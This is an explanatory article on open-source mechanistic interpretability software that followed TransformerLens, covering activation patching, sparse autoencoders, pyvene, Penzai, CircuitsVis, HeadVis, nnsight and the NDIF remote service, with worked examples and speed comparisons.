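# Open-source tools for mechanistic interpretability after TransformerLens, 2024 to 2025

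## What interpretability software does, and what TransformerLens offered

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research in which people read and change the values inside a trained neural network to work out how it computes its outputs. Most of the work is on language models. It needs special software because ordinary programs for running these models return text and discard nearly all the intermediate values. TransformerLens, a Python library the researcher Neel Nanda released in 2022, became the field's early standard tool. Other open-source tools spread in 2024 and 2025, partly to do things TransformerLens could not.

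### Inside a language model

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Most language models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, which in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model from OpenAI, has 768 numbers. Each layer of the model then adds to that vector in turn. Researchers call this running vector the token's residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's vector into one score for each token in its vocabulary. It then turns these scores, called logits, into probabilities.

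An activation is any value, or array of values, that the network computes while processing an input. Activations change with each input, unlike the weights, which stay fixed after training.

The layers are either attention layers, which move information between tokens, or MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which process each token separately. A 2021 article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes both kinds as reading from the residual stream and adding their results back into it. An attention layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector for every token. It weights the current token and each earlier one by how well their keys match the current token's query, then adds up their value vectors in proportion to those weights. In "The Eiffel Tower is in", heads can carry information about the landmark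 from "Tower" to "in", where the model has to predict "Paris".

Researchers access activations with a hook, a function attached to a part of the model that runs when that part computes and can read or overwrite its values. PyTorch, the programming library behind most of these models, has hooks built in. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta (one whose parameters anyone can download). The prompt is "The truth is the". A hook on one MLP layer sets three neurons, which are single numbers in that layer's hidden vector, to 10 at the last token, and the model then produces "lie" instead of "truth". The hook and the run take six lines of code, but the researcher has to know the names of this model's parts, which differ in other models.

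### Activation patching

A deliberate change to an activation during a run, made to see how the output changes, is an intervention. Setting neurons to 10 is a crude one. Activation patching, also called an interchange intervention, replaces an activation with the one that the same model computes on a different input. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the procedure with two prompts about landmarks:

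1. Run the model on a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and record the output. The two prompts should have the same number of tokens, so that positions line up.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one chosen activation with its saved value from the clean run.
4. Measure how far the output has moved back towards "Paris".
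5. Repeat for every layer, position or head of interest.

The usual measure is the logit difference, here the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". A recovery score puts it on a common scale:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

In an invented example, the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run, and 2 with one activation patched. The score is (2 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.75, so the patch restores three quarters of the gap. "Paris" is about 20 times as likely as "Rome" in the clean run, about a third as likely in the corrupted run, and about 7 times as likely after the patch. A score of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means full recovery. A negative score suggests that the component works against the right answer. Zhang and Nanda prefer logit differences to probabilities partly because probabilities can fail to reveal such components.

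The score reflects only what differs between the two prompts, so it misses a component that registers "this sentence is about a location", which does the same thing in both. The direction of the patch also matters, as *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains. Copying clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether the originals were necessary. Suppose the answer needs two heads. Restoring either one alone achieves nothing, since the other is still corrupted, but breaking either one destroys the answer. If one head is enough, restoring either one recovers the answer, and breaking only one leaves it intact. This redundancy occurs in real models, where "backup" heads take over part of the work when a researcher disables the main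 ones.

The choice of corruption can also change the finding. Some earlier work added random noise to the subject of the sentence instead of swapping in another landmark. Zhang and Nanda tried both methods on factual recall in GPT-2 XL. Noise gave a clear peak in the MLP layers around layer 16, but the peak nearly vanished when they swapped the subject. Across their settings, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. They suspect that noise pushes the model into states it never reaches on normal text, and recommend swapping.

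### Sparse autoencoders

Patching can locate a piece of information without showing how the numbers there encode it. The encoding is hard to read from single neurons because many of them respond to unrelated things. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI described a neuron in an image classifier that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. One explanation is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, and so stores each concept as a direction, meaning a pattern across many neurons. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) cites several lines of evidence that a large part of a language model's activations are sums of a few such directions, but it is difficult to identify which ones.

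A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to find them. It has an encoder and a decoder. For an activation *x*:

encoder: *f* = σ(*W*<sub>enc</sub> *x* + *b*<sub>enc</sub>)

decoder: *x̂* = *W*<sub>dec</sub> *f* + *b*<sub>dec</sub>

loss: ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ · (sparsity penalty on *f*)

The encoder turns the activation into a much longer list of strengths, *f*. The function σ keeps them from going negative. The decoder multiplies each strength by a learned direction, a column of *W*<sub>dec</sub>, and adds up the results to rebuild the activation. A latent is one of these directions together with its strength on a given input.

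The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error. With that part alone, the network could rebuild the activation by mixing thousands of directions at once, which would be no easier to read than the original. The second part, the sparsity penalty, keeps all but a few latents at zero on any input, and the number λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. Early versions penalised the sum of the latents' strengths, while Lieberum and colleagues penalise the number of active latents. Neither part requires a latent to mean anything to a person, so researchers have to check that afterwards, usually by reading the texts on which it is active.

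### TransformerLens

Nanda had worked on the interpretability team at Anthropic, which had built an internal tool called Garcon so that researchers could inspect models too large for one machine. After leaving to do independent research, Nanda was "extremely frustrated by the state of open source tooling", according to the description of TransformerLens 1.0. There was good free software for using and training models but little for studying their internals. Nanda's library, first named EasyTransformer, borrowed much of its interface from Garcon.

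TransformerLens' central design choice was to reimplement the models. It contained a single transformer implementation, `HookedTransformer`, flexible enough to reproduce many GPT-style models, and loaded each model's published weights into it, usually from the Hugging Face model library. Every supported model therefore had the same hook points under the same names. For example, `blocks.6.hook_resid_post` is the residual stream after layer 6 (counting from 0) in any of them, so researchers could run an experiment written for one model on another by changing the model name. Nanda acknowledged in TransformerLens' *Getting Started* that this design made the model code hard to read.

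One command, `run_with_cache`, runs the model and returns a dictionary of almost all its activations. Another, `run_with_hooks`, attaches the user's functions for a single run. A beginner needs little else for activation patching, as Stefan Heimersheim showed in a tutorial posted as StefanHex in January 2023. The prompt is "Her name was Alex Hart. When Alex", which the model should continue with "Hart". Heimersheim saved the activations from a second prompt with the surname "Carroll", then copied the residual stream at the surname's position, after layer 6 of GPT-2, into the original run. The model's preferred answer changed to "Carroll". Patching one head at a time in a two-layer model then identified the attention head that copies the surname to the end of the sentence, and its attention pattern was consistent with that role.

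All of this could run in a web browser on a free Google Colab account because the models were small. After one layer of GPT-2 small, the residual stream for a 12-token prompt is 9,216 numbers, or about 37 kilobytes, so saving everything takes very little memory. Patching it at every layer and position takes 144 short runs. Nanda wanted the time between having an idea and seeing its result to be as short as possible, and argued that many open problems in the field needed only a small model. Callum McDougall later used TransformerLens to write the interpretability exercises of the ARENA course, with solutions, and the project directs beginners to them on its own pages.

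### Its limits, and version 3

Rewriting the models also caused most of the library's problems. Developers had to reimplement each new architecture in TransformerLens before anyone could study it there, and any difference from the original was a possible bug. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026) counts roughly two dozen supported model families as of version 2.0 in 2024 and acknowledges that support for new models came late. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues write that the library worked only with transformer language models.

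TransformerLens converted model weights into a standard format. By default, it merged the scaling weights of each normalisation step into the layer that follows, and subtracted averages that do not affect the predictions. This simplifies some analyses, such as splitting a logit into the contributions of each layer, but the internal values no longer match those of the original model, which matters when comparing results across tools.

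Johnson (2024), in *Penzai + Treescope*, also wrote that TransformerLens did not support efficient sampling or computation on several devices. This was slightly too strong. Sampling means generating text token by token, and doing it efficiently requires storing the keys and values of earlier tokens instead of recomputing them. TransformerLens could store them, but not reliably. Its *Releases* for version 2.9.0, in November 2024, include a fix for "weird outputs" from one model family when the store was on. The notes for version 2.14.0, in February 2025, still described support for several graphics processors (GPUs) as experimental. Johnson also objected that users had to keep track of which hooks were attached. A hook left attached by mistake alters every later run.

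Version 3.0, released in April 2026, drops the rewriting. Its new loader, TransformerBridge, wraps the original Hugging Face model. A short adapter for each architecture identifies the attention, MLP and other layers in the original code and places hook points with uniform names on them. Larson, the main maintainer since February 2026, reports support for 48 architectures and 9,000 models at launch. The architectures include Mamba, which is not a transformer and whose support is still experimental. The bridge leaves the weights as published unless users request the old conversion. `HookedTransformer` still works, but the maintainers have marked it for removal in the next major version.

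TransformerLens' current reference page, *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module*, documents settings that split a model across several GPUs and a way to load quantized models, which store their weights in fewer bits to save memory. The bridge could not load a model across several GPUs at launch, and the project's TransformerLens migration guide, which is out of date on this point, still lists the option as missing. Text generation now stores keys and values by default, and users can also call Hugging Face's own generation code.

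Version 3 addresses most of the early complaints but gives users somewhat less control. Hugging Face's code now runs the loop over layers, so a user can stop a run at an intermediate layer but can no longer start one there. Hooks added by hand still stay attached until the user removes them.

### The tools that followed

Three of the other tools began in 2023 but spread later: CircuitsVis, which draws attention patterns and was part of Heimersheim's tutorial that January; nnsight, which runs interventions on any PyTorch model; and Neuronpedia, a website for browsing the latents of sparse autoencoders. The rest date from 2024. *pyvene* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) presented a library for describing and sharing interventions in March. SAELens, which is for training sparse autoencoders, took over the sparse autoencoder code that TransformerLens dropped in version 2.0. The paper on NDIF,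 a shared service that runs nnsight experiments on large models, followed in July. Two more papers appeared in August, one on Penzai, Johnson's library for editing models directly, and one on Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's free collection of trained sparse autoencoders.

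## Editing and displaying a model locally with pyvene, Penzai and CircuitsVis

TransformerLens users originally wrote interventions as Python functions and attached them to a rewritten copy of the model. Two libraries from 2024 offered other ways to intervene on a model locally. In pyvene, from Stanford, the user describes an intervention in a short configuration, and the library applies it to the original PyTorch model. In Penzai, from Google DeepMind, the user edits the model itself. CircuitsVis only draws the results.

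### Interventions as configurations

A pyvene configuration lists what to change and how. This one replaces the output of a model's first MLP layer (pyvene counts from 0) with other values:

`{"layer": 0, "component": "mlp_output", "intervention_type": pv.VanillaIntervention}`

The user gives pyvene the configuration and a model, and pyvene attaches getter hooks, which save activations, and setter hooks, which overwrite them. At run time the user supplies the texts and chooses which tokens' activations to change, or even which individual numbers within them.

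Wu and colleagues illustrate activation patching with a base prompt, "The capital of Spain is", and a source prompt, "The capital of Italy is". pyvene runs the source prompt while a getter hook saves the activation at position 3, which is "Italy" when counting from 0. pyvene then runs the base prompt, and a setter hook replaces the values at "Spain" with the saved ones. If the activation carries the country, the model should now answer "Rome". The printed example swaps only 3 of the 768 numbers in the MLP output, so it mainly demonstrates the format.

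A configuration can also combine several swaps. Using the same base prompt, Wu and colleagues made two swaps in the residual stream after layer 3. They replaced the activation of "capital" with that of "language" from the prompt "The language of Spain is", and the activation of "Spain" with that of "Italy". If both swaps worked, the model would continue as though it had read "The language of Italy is". "Italian" was among the model's five highest-scoring next tokens.

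Since a configuration is data and not a program, pyvene can save it to a file with any trained parameters and upload it to Hugging Face, so another researcher can load the same altered model. According to *Introduction to pyvene* (Wu, 2024), saving works with the built-in intervention types. Users can also write interventions as their own functions, but then they have to share the code.

pyvene also works on recurrent networks, which ordinary hooks handle badly. A recurrent network reads its input one step at a time and runs the same component at every step. PyTorch triggers a hook whenever its component runs, so a hook meant for step 3 would overwrite every other step too. pyvene keeps a counter for each hook and acts only at the chosen step. In one example it sets a small recurrent network's state to zero at step 3 only. Users of other libraries could write such a counter by hand, but pyvene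 has it built in. The counter is useful for transformers too, because a transformer that is generating text runs all its layers again for each new token.

### Trained interventions and the trouble with probes

Swapping a whole activation is an imprecise test because the residual stream at "Spain" holds much besides the identity of the country, and the swap replaces all of it. Distributed alignment search (DAS), a 2023 method from Atticus Geiger and colleagues, looks for a small part of the activation that is enough to produce the same effect when swapped. pyvene includes DAS as one of several interventions with trainable parameters.

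In the simplest case that part is a single direction, a vector *v* of length 1. For a base activation *b* and a source activation *s*, the intervention is:

*b*<sub>new</sub> = *b* + (*v*·*s* − *v*·*b*) *v*

The product *v*·*b* measures how far *b* extends along *v*. The formula replaces the base activation's value along *v* with the source's and leaves directions perpendicular to *v* unchanged. For example, if *v* = (0.6, 0.8), *b* = (1, 2) and *s* = (3, 0), then *v*·*b* is 2.2 and *v*·*s* is 1.8, so the new activation is (1, 2) − 0.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.76, 1.68).

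The researcher finds *v* by training. They first decide what the output should be if the hypothesis is right, for example "Rome" after a swap from the Italian prompt. pyvene performs the swap with the current *v*, measures how far the output is from that prediction, and adjusts *v* to reduce the gap. The model's weights stay fixed. After training on many pairs of prompts, the researcher measures the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps that produce the predicted output.

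Wu and colleagues used DAS to look for where the open-weight model Pythia-6.9B represents gender. Their prompts had the form "John walked because" or "Sarah walked because", and the model had to continue with "he" or "she". They used 47 typically male and 10 typically female names, and the model always chose the expected pronoun. At every layer and token position, they trained a one-dimensional intervention on the residual stream. Replacing the value along that dimension in a female-name prompt with the value from a male-name prompt should make the model produce "he".

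For comparison, Wu and colleagues trained a linear probe at each of the same places. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from an activation without changing the model. The probes scored 100% almost everywhere, while the trained interventions succeeded at far fewer places. They conclude that a probe can do well on activations that play no causal part in the task. This is plausible because attention can copy information about the name to later tokens where nothing uses it.

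The probes' task was also easy, because Pythia-6.9B's residual stream has 4,096 numbers per token, and a linear classifier with that many inputs can split 57 names into almost any two groups. A perfect score on the names a probe was trained on would therefore mean little.

Results from the trained interventions also need some caution. As with other patching, redundancy can make a swap fail even at a position the model uses. A success shows that moving the activation along *v* can switch the pronoun, but *v* was trained to do that, so the model may not normally rely on that direction alone.

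Wu and colleagues also reproduced causal tracing, a well-known 2022 experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues, in about 20 lines of code. Causal tracing is activation patching with random noise as the corruption, applied here to the subject of the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown". In GPT-2 XL, this takes 336 runs for each type of component (48 layers times 7 token positions). The result matched the original, though the experiment has the weakness of noise corruption that Zhang and Nanda had already described.

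Wu and colleagues acknowledge that pyvene's support for complex interventions makes it less efficient, and they list running it across several GPUs and machines as a future goal. The library's tutorial includes a way to run it on NDIF. Wu and colleagues still described pyvene as under active development in November 2026, but the latest release on PyPI, the Python package index, is version 0.1.8, from 26 May 2025.

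### Penzai: the model as an editable tree

Penzai runs on JAX, Google's alternative to PyTorch. JAX gets much of its speed from transforming and compiling functions, which works best when a function's output depends only on its inputs. Hooks break that condition because they change what a function does from outside it, so Johnson designed Penzai to work without them.

A Penzai model is a tree of small parts. The lowest parts are single operations, such as multiplying by a weight matrix or applying a softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights that add up to 1. The parts above them only combine other parts, for example by running them in sequence. Penzai leaves out the settings and branches that often determine which code runs in an ordinary model implementation, so the printed tree lists every operation the model will perform.

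The user edits the model by selecting parts of its tree with `pz.select`. To record or alter every attention pattern, for example, a researcher uses `at_instances_of(pz.nn.Attention)` to find all the attention layers, makes a second selection to find the softmax inside each one, and calls `insert_after` to add a new layer after it. The new layer receives the attention weights and can save or change them before passing them on. These edits produce a new copy of the model, which shares its unchanged weights with the original in memory. The original behaves as before, so the user cannot leave a hook attached to it by mistake.

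Penzai also names the axes of its arrays. An array of attention weights might have the axes "heads", "seq" for the token that attends and "kv_seq" for the token it attends to. In most libraries the user must remember which axis comes first. Penzai's layers use only the axes they need and repeat the calculation over all others, so a researcher can add an axis without rewriting any layer.

Treescope, the viewer that Johnson designed alongside Penzai, displays these trees in a notebook. Users click to open or close each part, and a button beside each part copies the code for accessing it. Treescope draws an array of numbers as a coloured picture with a summary of the values. It also displays PyTorch models and arrays, and is now a separate package that works without Penzai.

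### Finding the heads that copy

Penzai's tutorial *Induction Heads in Gemma 7B* (2024) uses these parts together on an open-weight Google model. An induction head is an attention head that helps a model continue a repeated sequence by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and attending to the token that came next. The tutorial's main input is a string of 20 random digits, written twice. Gemma's accuracy was about 5–10% in the first copy and rose to about 80–100% after the first four digits of the second.

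To find the heads responsible for the copying, the tutorial inserts a layer after every attention softmax to record the attention patterns of all 448 heads. An induction head should attend 19 tokens back, and about six heads clearly did. The tutorial then redirects the attention of the ten best candidates to the start-of-text token, where they tend to attend when there is nothing to copy. This largely stopped Gemma from repeating the digits. Removing four of the heads was enough to stop the copying, and restoring any one of the four brought it back.

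The tutorial then replaces the value vectors of those four heads with ones from a different digit string, and Gemma assigns high probability to the other string's digits. But transplanting the heads' attention patterns into a text without repetition did not start copying, even when the values were transplanted too. Whether Gemma copies at all seems to depend on something else in the model. The tutorial presents this as exploration, not a rigorous study. Removing the ten heads had little effect on ordinary sentences, so they cannot explain all of Gemma's copying.

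The last part of the analysis uses an edit that would be awkward with hooks, replacing MLP layers with linear approximations. A hook receives the values that enter or leave a layer. Here the researcher needs the layer itself, as a function to differentiate:

*f*(*b*) ≈ *f*(*a*) + *f*′(*a*)(*b* − *a*)

In this formula *f* is the MLP layer, *a* is its input with the four heads removed and *b* is its input with them restored. JAX computes the derivative, and `pz.select` swaps each MLP layer for one that performs this calculation. An extra named axis holds several versions of the run side by side, and added layers copy activations between them. The tutorial starts with the four heads removed and restores their effects one route at a time. After each step it measures the logit of the correct digit relative to the average for all ten digits:

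| Route restored | Change in relative logit |
| --- | --- |
| Directly to the output | +1.5 |
| Through the values that later heads copy | +1.1 |
| Through changes in where later heads attend | −0.9 |
| Through the linearised MLP layers | +3.7 |
| Through the full MLP layers | −1.7 |

The later MLP layers seem to amplify what the heads copy, and their nonlinear part then reduces it. These figures come from one digit string, and a different order of restoration could change them because the routes interact.

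Penzai is flexible but takes work to adopt. Most open models and interpretability tools use PyTorch, so a newcomer has to learn JAX as well as Penzai's own conventions. Penzai also needs its own version of each model, the same requirement that slowed TransformerLens. It can load the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and GPT-NeoX/Pythia families, but someone has to rebuild any other architecture from its parts. One advantage of JAX is that it makes it easy to spread a model over several processors. The Gemma 7B tutorial needs at least 24 gigabytes of accelerator memory, but there is a version for the smaller Gemma 2B.

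Penzai's development appears to have stopped or slowed greatly. Version 0.2.5, released on 8 April 2025, was still the latest in November 2026. Google does not officially support the library. The *penzai* entry in Cloudsmith's package directory listed 1,774 weekly downloads in April 2026 but only three other projects that depended on it. Many package downloads are automated, so the download count is weak evidence of active users.

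### From PySvelte to CircuitsVis

Researchers usually work with neural networks in Python, but the best tools for interactive graphics are web tools that use JavaScript. Anthropic built PySvelte so that a researcher could write a graphic with web tools and colleagues could call it from Python. Anthropic described it as "totally unsupported" and closed the repository to changes on 23 December 2021. The public version had only one substantial graphic, for attention patterns. It was also hard to install because it had to compile its graphics with separate JavaScript software, which often failed in hosted notebooks such as Colab.

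Neel Nanda forked PySvelte, but it was still difficult to install. Alan Cooney and Nanda then built CircuitsVis with the JavaScript library React. TransformerLensOrg's *CircuitsVis* (2022) repository dates from November 2022, although its recommended citation gives 2023. Python users install CircuitsVis with one command, and the notebook downloads ready-made graphics from the web. Only people who want to create new graphics need the JavaScript tools.

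CircuitsVis needs no access to the model. For its simplest graphic, the user supplies a list of tokens and a number for each, and CircuitsVis colours the text accordingly. The attention graphic takes the tokens and an array of attention weights, arranged by head, attending token and attended token. The weights can come from any library. TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* uses this graphic to show every head in the first layer of GPT-2. Each head appears as a small grid, and hovering over a head or token shows its pattern. CircuitsVis graphics also work in ordinary web pages, which makes them convenient for published articles.

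Treescope is more useful at an earlier stage of the work. It can display the model's structure and draw almost any array without instructions, including the patterns of all 448 Gemma heads in one figure. CircuitsVis handles fewer kinds of data but keeps the text in view, which makes it easier to see which words a head connects. As of March 2025, the CircuitsVis code had last changed in December 2024.

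### HeadVis

An attention pattern on one prompt can mislead, because the same head may behave differently on other text. HeadVis, which Anthropic released in May 2026, displays a head's behaviour across a large dataset. The user picks a head from a scatter plot, such as one with a high induction score, and browses the texts where it attends most strongly. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) tried the tool on Claude Haiku 3.5 in *HeadVis*.

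One attention head they examined was already known to help the model track line width. In HeadVis they saw that it also connects the pieces of long words and of years, such as "1" and "776" in 1776. These behaviours formed separate clusters in a plot of the head's activations. But when they tried every year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit the display had not suggested.

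Another head was harder to interpret because it attended between places and people with no obvious rule. Luger and colleagues typed in their own sentences and found that it often attends to the item that does not belong. They then wrote 185 sentences that listed five cities as belonging to one country, with one foreign city among them. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any other city. The rule was much less clear on ordinary text, and they think it describes only part of what the head does.

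HeadVis can also show why a head attends from one token to another, if the user has a sparse autoencoder or similar dictionary for the model. In a poem, one head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The latents that contributed most to this attention represented the shared vowel sound, so the head was matching rhymes rather than repeated words.

Anyone can browse all the heads of Gemma 3 1B, and some from Haiku 3.5, in HeadVis's online demonstrations. Using HeadVis on another model takes more work because Anthropic's *headvis* contains the complete display but only outlines of the programs that collect the data and respond to new sentences. Anthropic suggests that users have Claude Code, its coding agent, write the missing parts for their own model. Anthropic does not maintain this code or PySvelte.

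## Studying models too large to run locally with nnsight and NDIF

TransformerLens, pyvene and Penzai normally run a model on hardware that the researcher controls, which rules out the largest models for most researchers. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues tried to measure the effect on the field by noting the largest model in each of 184 interpretability papers. In 60.6% of the papers since February 2023, that model scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge on which guessing gives 25%. In response, they built nnsight, a library for writing experiments on a model's internals, and NDIF (the National Deep Inference Fabric), a service that keeps large models loaded and runs those experiments on them.

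### The gap between the models people study and the best ones

The sample came from the 411 works cited in a 2024 review of interpretability research by Ferrando and colleagues. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues removed anything from before 2019, surveys and other works without experiments, and papers that studied only closed models, custom models or networks other than transformers. They then looked up the MMLU score of the largest model in each remaining paper. Some models, mostly older ones similar to Google's BERT, had no published score, so the team estimated it from models of similar size.

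They also found that the median open-weight language model released in 2019–2020 was 2.7 times as large as the median model in the research papers. By 2024 the ratio had risen to 10.3.

Better open-weight models were available for part of this period, so a shortage of them cannot fully explain the gap. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suggest that cost and engineering also held researchers back. The memory requirements make this plausible. In the usual 16-bit format each parameter takes two bytes, so GPT-2 small needs about 250 megabytes and a model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 gigabytes. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, needs about 810 gigabytes, more than eight 80-gigabyte GPUs can hold. A researcher has to split such a model across machines and adapt the experiment to the split.

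But the survey didn't record why researchers chose the models they studied. Some prefer small models because experiments run faster and the results are easier to check, and Nanda had argued that many open problems didn't require larger ones. Papers also take months to write, so they lag behind new model releases. And the sample includes only papers cited in one review.

### Writing an experiment in nnsight

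nnsight wraps a PyTorch model so that the user can refer to the input or output of any part by name. The user writes the experiment inside a Python `with` block, called a tracing context. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues use it to repeat the "The truth is the" example, in which changing three neurons in Llama 3.1 8B turns "truth" into "lie":

```
with lm.trace(prompt, remote=True):
    mlp.input[:, -1, neurons] = 10
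    out = lm.output.save()
```

Here `lm` is the model, and `mlp` is the last weight matrix in layer 16's MLP, which takes the neurons as its input. The list `neurons` contains 394, 5490 and 8929, and `-1` selects the last token. These three lines are equivalent to six lines of ordinary hook code.

In the 2024 design, nnsight recorded the lines inside the block instead of running them. The model had not started yet, so `mlp.input` had no value. nnsight supplied a stand-in, called a proxy, and noted every operation the user applied to it. At the end of the block, it went through these steps:

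1. It assembled the recorded operations into an intervention graph, a diagram of which values feed into which operations.
2. It joined this graph to the model's own. The connections are getters and setters, which read and overwrite values as in pyvene. Here a getter delivered the values of the neurons, and a setter passed the altered values to the weight matrix.
3. It ran the joined graph. Layers 0 to 15 worked as usual, the intervention wrote 10 into the three neurons, and the rest of the model continued from there.
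4. It kept the values that the user had marked with `.save()` and deleted the others as soon as no later step needed them.

The joined graph must not contain a cycle, a path of connections that leads back to its start. Within one run, a user can copy the output of layer 5 into layer 16 but not the reverse, because layer 16 depends on layer 5. To copy the output of layer 16 into layer 5, the user has to save it in one run and insert it in a second. nnsight can send both runs to the server as one request, called a session, so the saved value can stay on the server.

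Activation patching takes one line of code inside the block. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give Llama 3.1 8B two prompts at once, "The Colosseum is located in the city of" and "The Louvre is located in the city of". At layer 5, they copy the residual stream from the last token of "Colosseum" to the last token of "Louvre", which changes the model's answer to the second prompt from "Paris" to "Rome". Both prompts pass through each layer together, so they don't need an earlier run to save activations.

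By default, nnsight runs the model on the user's own machine, which needs about 16 gigabytes of memory to hold the weights of Llama 3.1 8B. With `remote=True`, the 2024 version converted the intervention graph to text and sent it to NDIF, which ran it on its own copy of the model and returned only the saved values. The user's computer needed only the model's structure and the shapes of its weight matrices, not the weights themselves. A researcher can therefore test an experiment on a small model locally and then run nearly the same code on a very large one.

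### What replaced the graph

Later versions of nnsight no longer build this graph, which limited users to operations that nnsight could represent in it. On 20 June 2025, NDIF (2025) announced a test release of version 0.5, which dropped the proxies and allowed any code inside a tracing context.

In version 0.6.2, NDIF's *nnsight* copies the user's code out of the block and runs it as ordinary Python in a separate thread, alongside the model. When the code accesses a layer's output, the thread pauses until the model reaches that layer and a hook delivers the actual value. The code can then read or change the value before the model continues.

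The code must therefore follow the order in which the model runs. A user who asks for layer 5 and then layer 2 gets an error, because layer 2 has already finished. This rule is stricter than the ban on cycles, since reading two layers in the wrong order creates no cycle. The latest version, 0.8.4, dates from 23 November 2026. NDIF's *nnsight* still tells users to write interventions in the order they happen, and `remote=True` still sends them to NDIF.

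nnsight works with image generators as well as language models. It can also train small additions to a model and compute gradients, which measure how much a small change in an activation would change the output. Callum McDougall wrote an nnsight tutorial for version 3.0 of the ARENA course, so its students can learn nnsight as well as TransformerLens.

### A shared copy of the model

A team at Northeastern University develops NDIF with a grant from the US National Science Foundation (NSF). NDIF runs on part of Delta, an NSF-funded computing system at the University of Illinois. Access is free and, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*, is for research and education users with a US affiliation or a US collaborator. Others can use nnsight on their own hardware, and the server code is public, so an institution with enough GPUs could set up its own version of NDIF. Workbench, a web application, lets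 users run experiments on NDIF's models without writing code.

As of June 2026, NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* listed one machine with eight H200 GPUs and six machines with four A40s each, or 32 GPUs in total. The featured models were Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and DeepSeek R1 with 671 billion. NDIF marked the two smaller models as "hot" and the two larger ones as "warm", which probably means that the larger ones need time to load. The eight H200s have about 1.1 terabytes of memory in total, which is enough for Llama 3.1 405B but not for both it and DeepSeek R1 at the same time.

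NDIF also reported more than 110 published papers that used nnsight or NDIF, and more than 1,200 members in its online community. In April 2026, NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* had reported over 100 universities and labs and over 1,000 research citations. None of these figures is broken down by whether people ran experiments on NDIF or only used nnsight on their own machines, so they are weak evidence of how much research on very large models NDIF has made possible.

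Users can share one copy of a model because an intervention changes a single run and leaves the stored weights alone. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe a system that runs requests to the same model one after another, and they planned to combine several users' requests into a single run later. Users need permission from a model's owner, which nnsight enforces by making them download the model's outline from Hugging Face first.

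The usual alternative to NDIF is to rent or reserve whole machines. Each researcher loads a separate copy of the model and keeps the GPUs occupied even while writing code or reading results. An NDIF experiment may need the GPUs for less than a second.

Petals, a 2023 system from Alexander Borzunov and colleagues, splits a large model across volunteers' computers, which each host a few layers and process the user's text in turn. Custom code runs on the user's own machine, so to change an activation, the user has to download it, edit it and upload it again before the model can continue. This is slow when the activations are large.

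Anthropic's internal tool Garcon was closer to NDIF because it ran researchers' code next to a large model on a remote cluster. But Garcon accepted arbitrary code, so it was unsafe for users to share a copy of the model, and each needed their own. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues presented the intervention graph as the solution. Now that nnsight accepts any Python code, NDIF presumably has to protect users from each other's code in some other way.

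### Speed

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared nnsight with TransformerLens, pyvene and baukit, an earlier library by David Bau, who also leads the NDIF project. They timed how long each library took to load a model and to patch activations for 32 sentences. The sentences came from a standard test in which the model has to work out which of two people receives something. All the libraries ran on one machine with four H100 GPUs. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

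| Library | Loading (seconds) | Patching (seconds) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| baukit | 4.5 | 0.352 |
| pyvene | 5.7 | 0.348 |
| nnsight | 6.0 | 0.335 |
| TransformerLens | 20.6 | 0.332 |

The patching times are nearly equal except on GPT-2 XL, where TransformerLens took 0.205 seconds and the others took about 0.073. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues conclude that researchers with their own machines should choose a library for its features and ease of use. They attribute TransformerLens's slow loading to the conversion of weights into a standard format. TransformerLens 3 skips that conversion by default, so the loading times may now be closer.

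A second test compared nnsight on a local machine with nnsight on an NDIF server, using Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Local loading time grew almost in proportion to model size, while NDIF's models were already loaded. Communication with the server added roughly the same delay to each patching run for models of every size. Overall, remote runs were faster for models of about 3 billion parameters and above.

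That threshold depends on how people work. A researcher who loads a model locally and then runs thousands of experiments waits for it to load only once, while every remote request adds a communication delay. Remote users may also have to wait for other people's experiments to finish. The comparison doesn't apply to models too large to run on the researcher's own hardware.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also set up private copies of NDIF and Petals, each on a single GPU, with a connection of about 60 megabytes per second. The two ran a model normally at about the same speed. NDIF was much faster at activation patching because it could patch the activations and calculate the logit difference on the server, then send back only the result.

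### Closed models

NDIF can host only models whose weights its operators can obtain, which excludes GPT-4, Claude and other closed models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe this as a key limitation, but say companies could adopt the same design themselves. Outside researchers would send in experiments and receive the values they requested, while the weights stayed on the company's servers.

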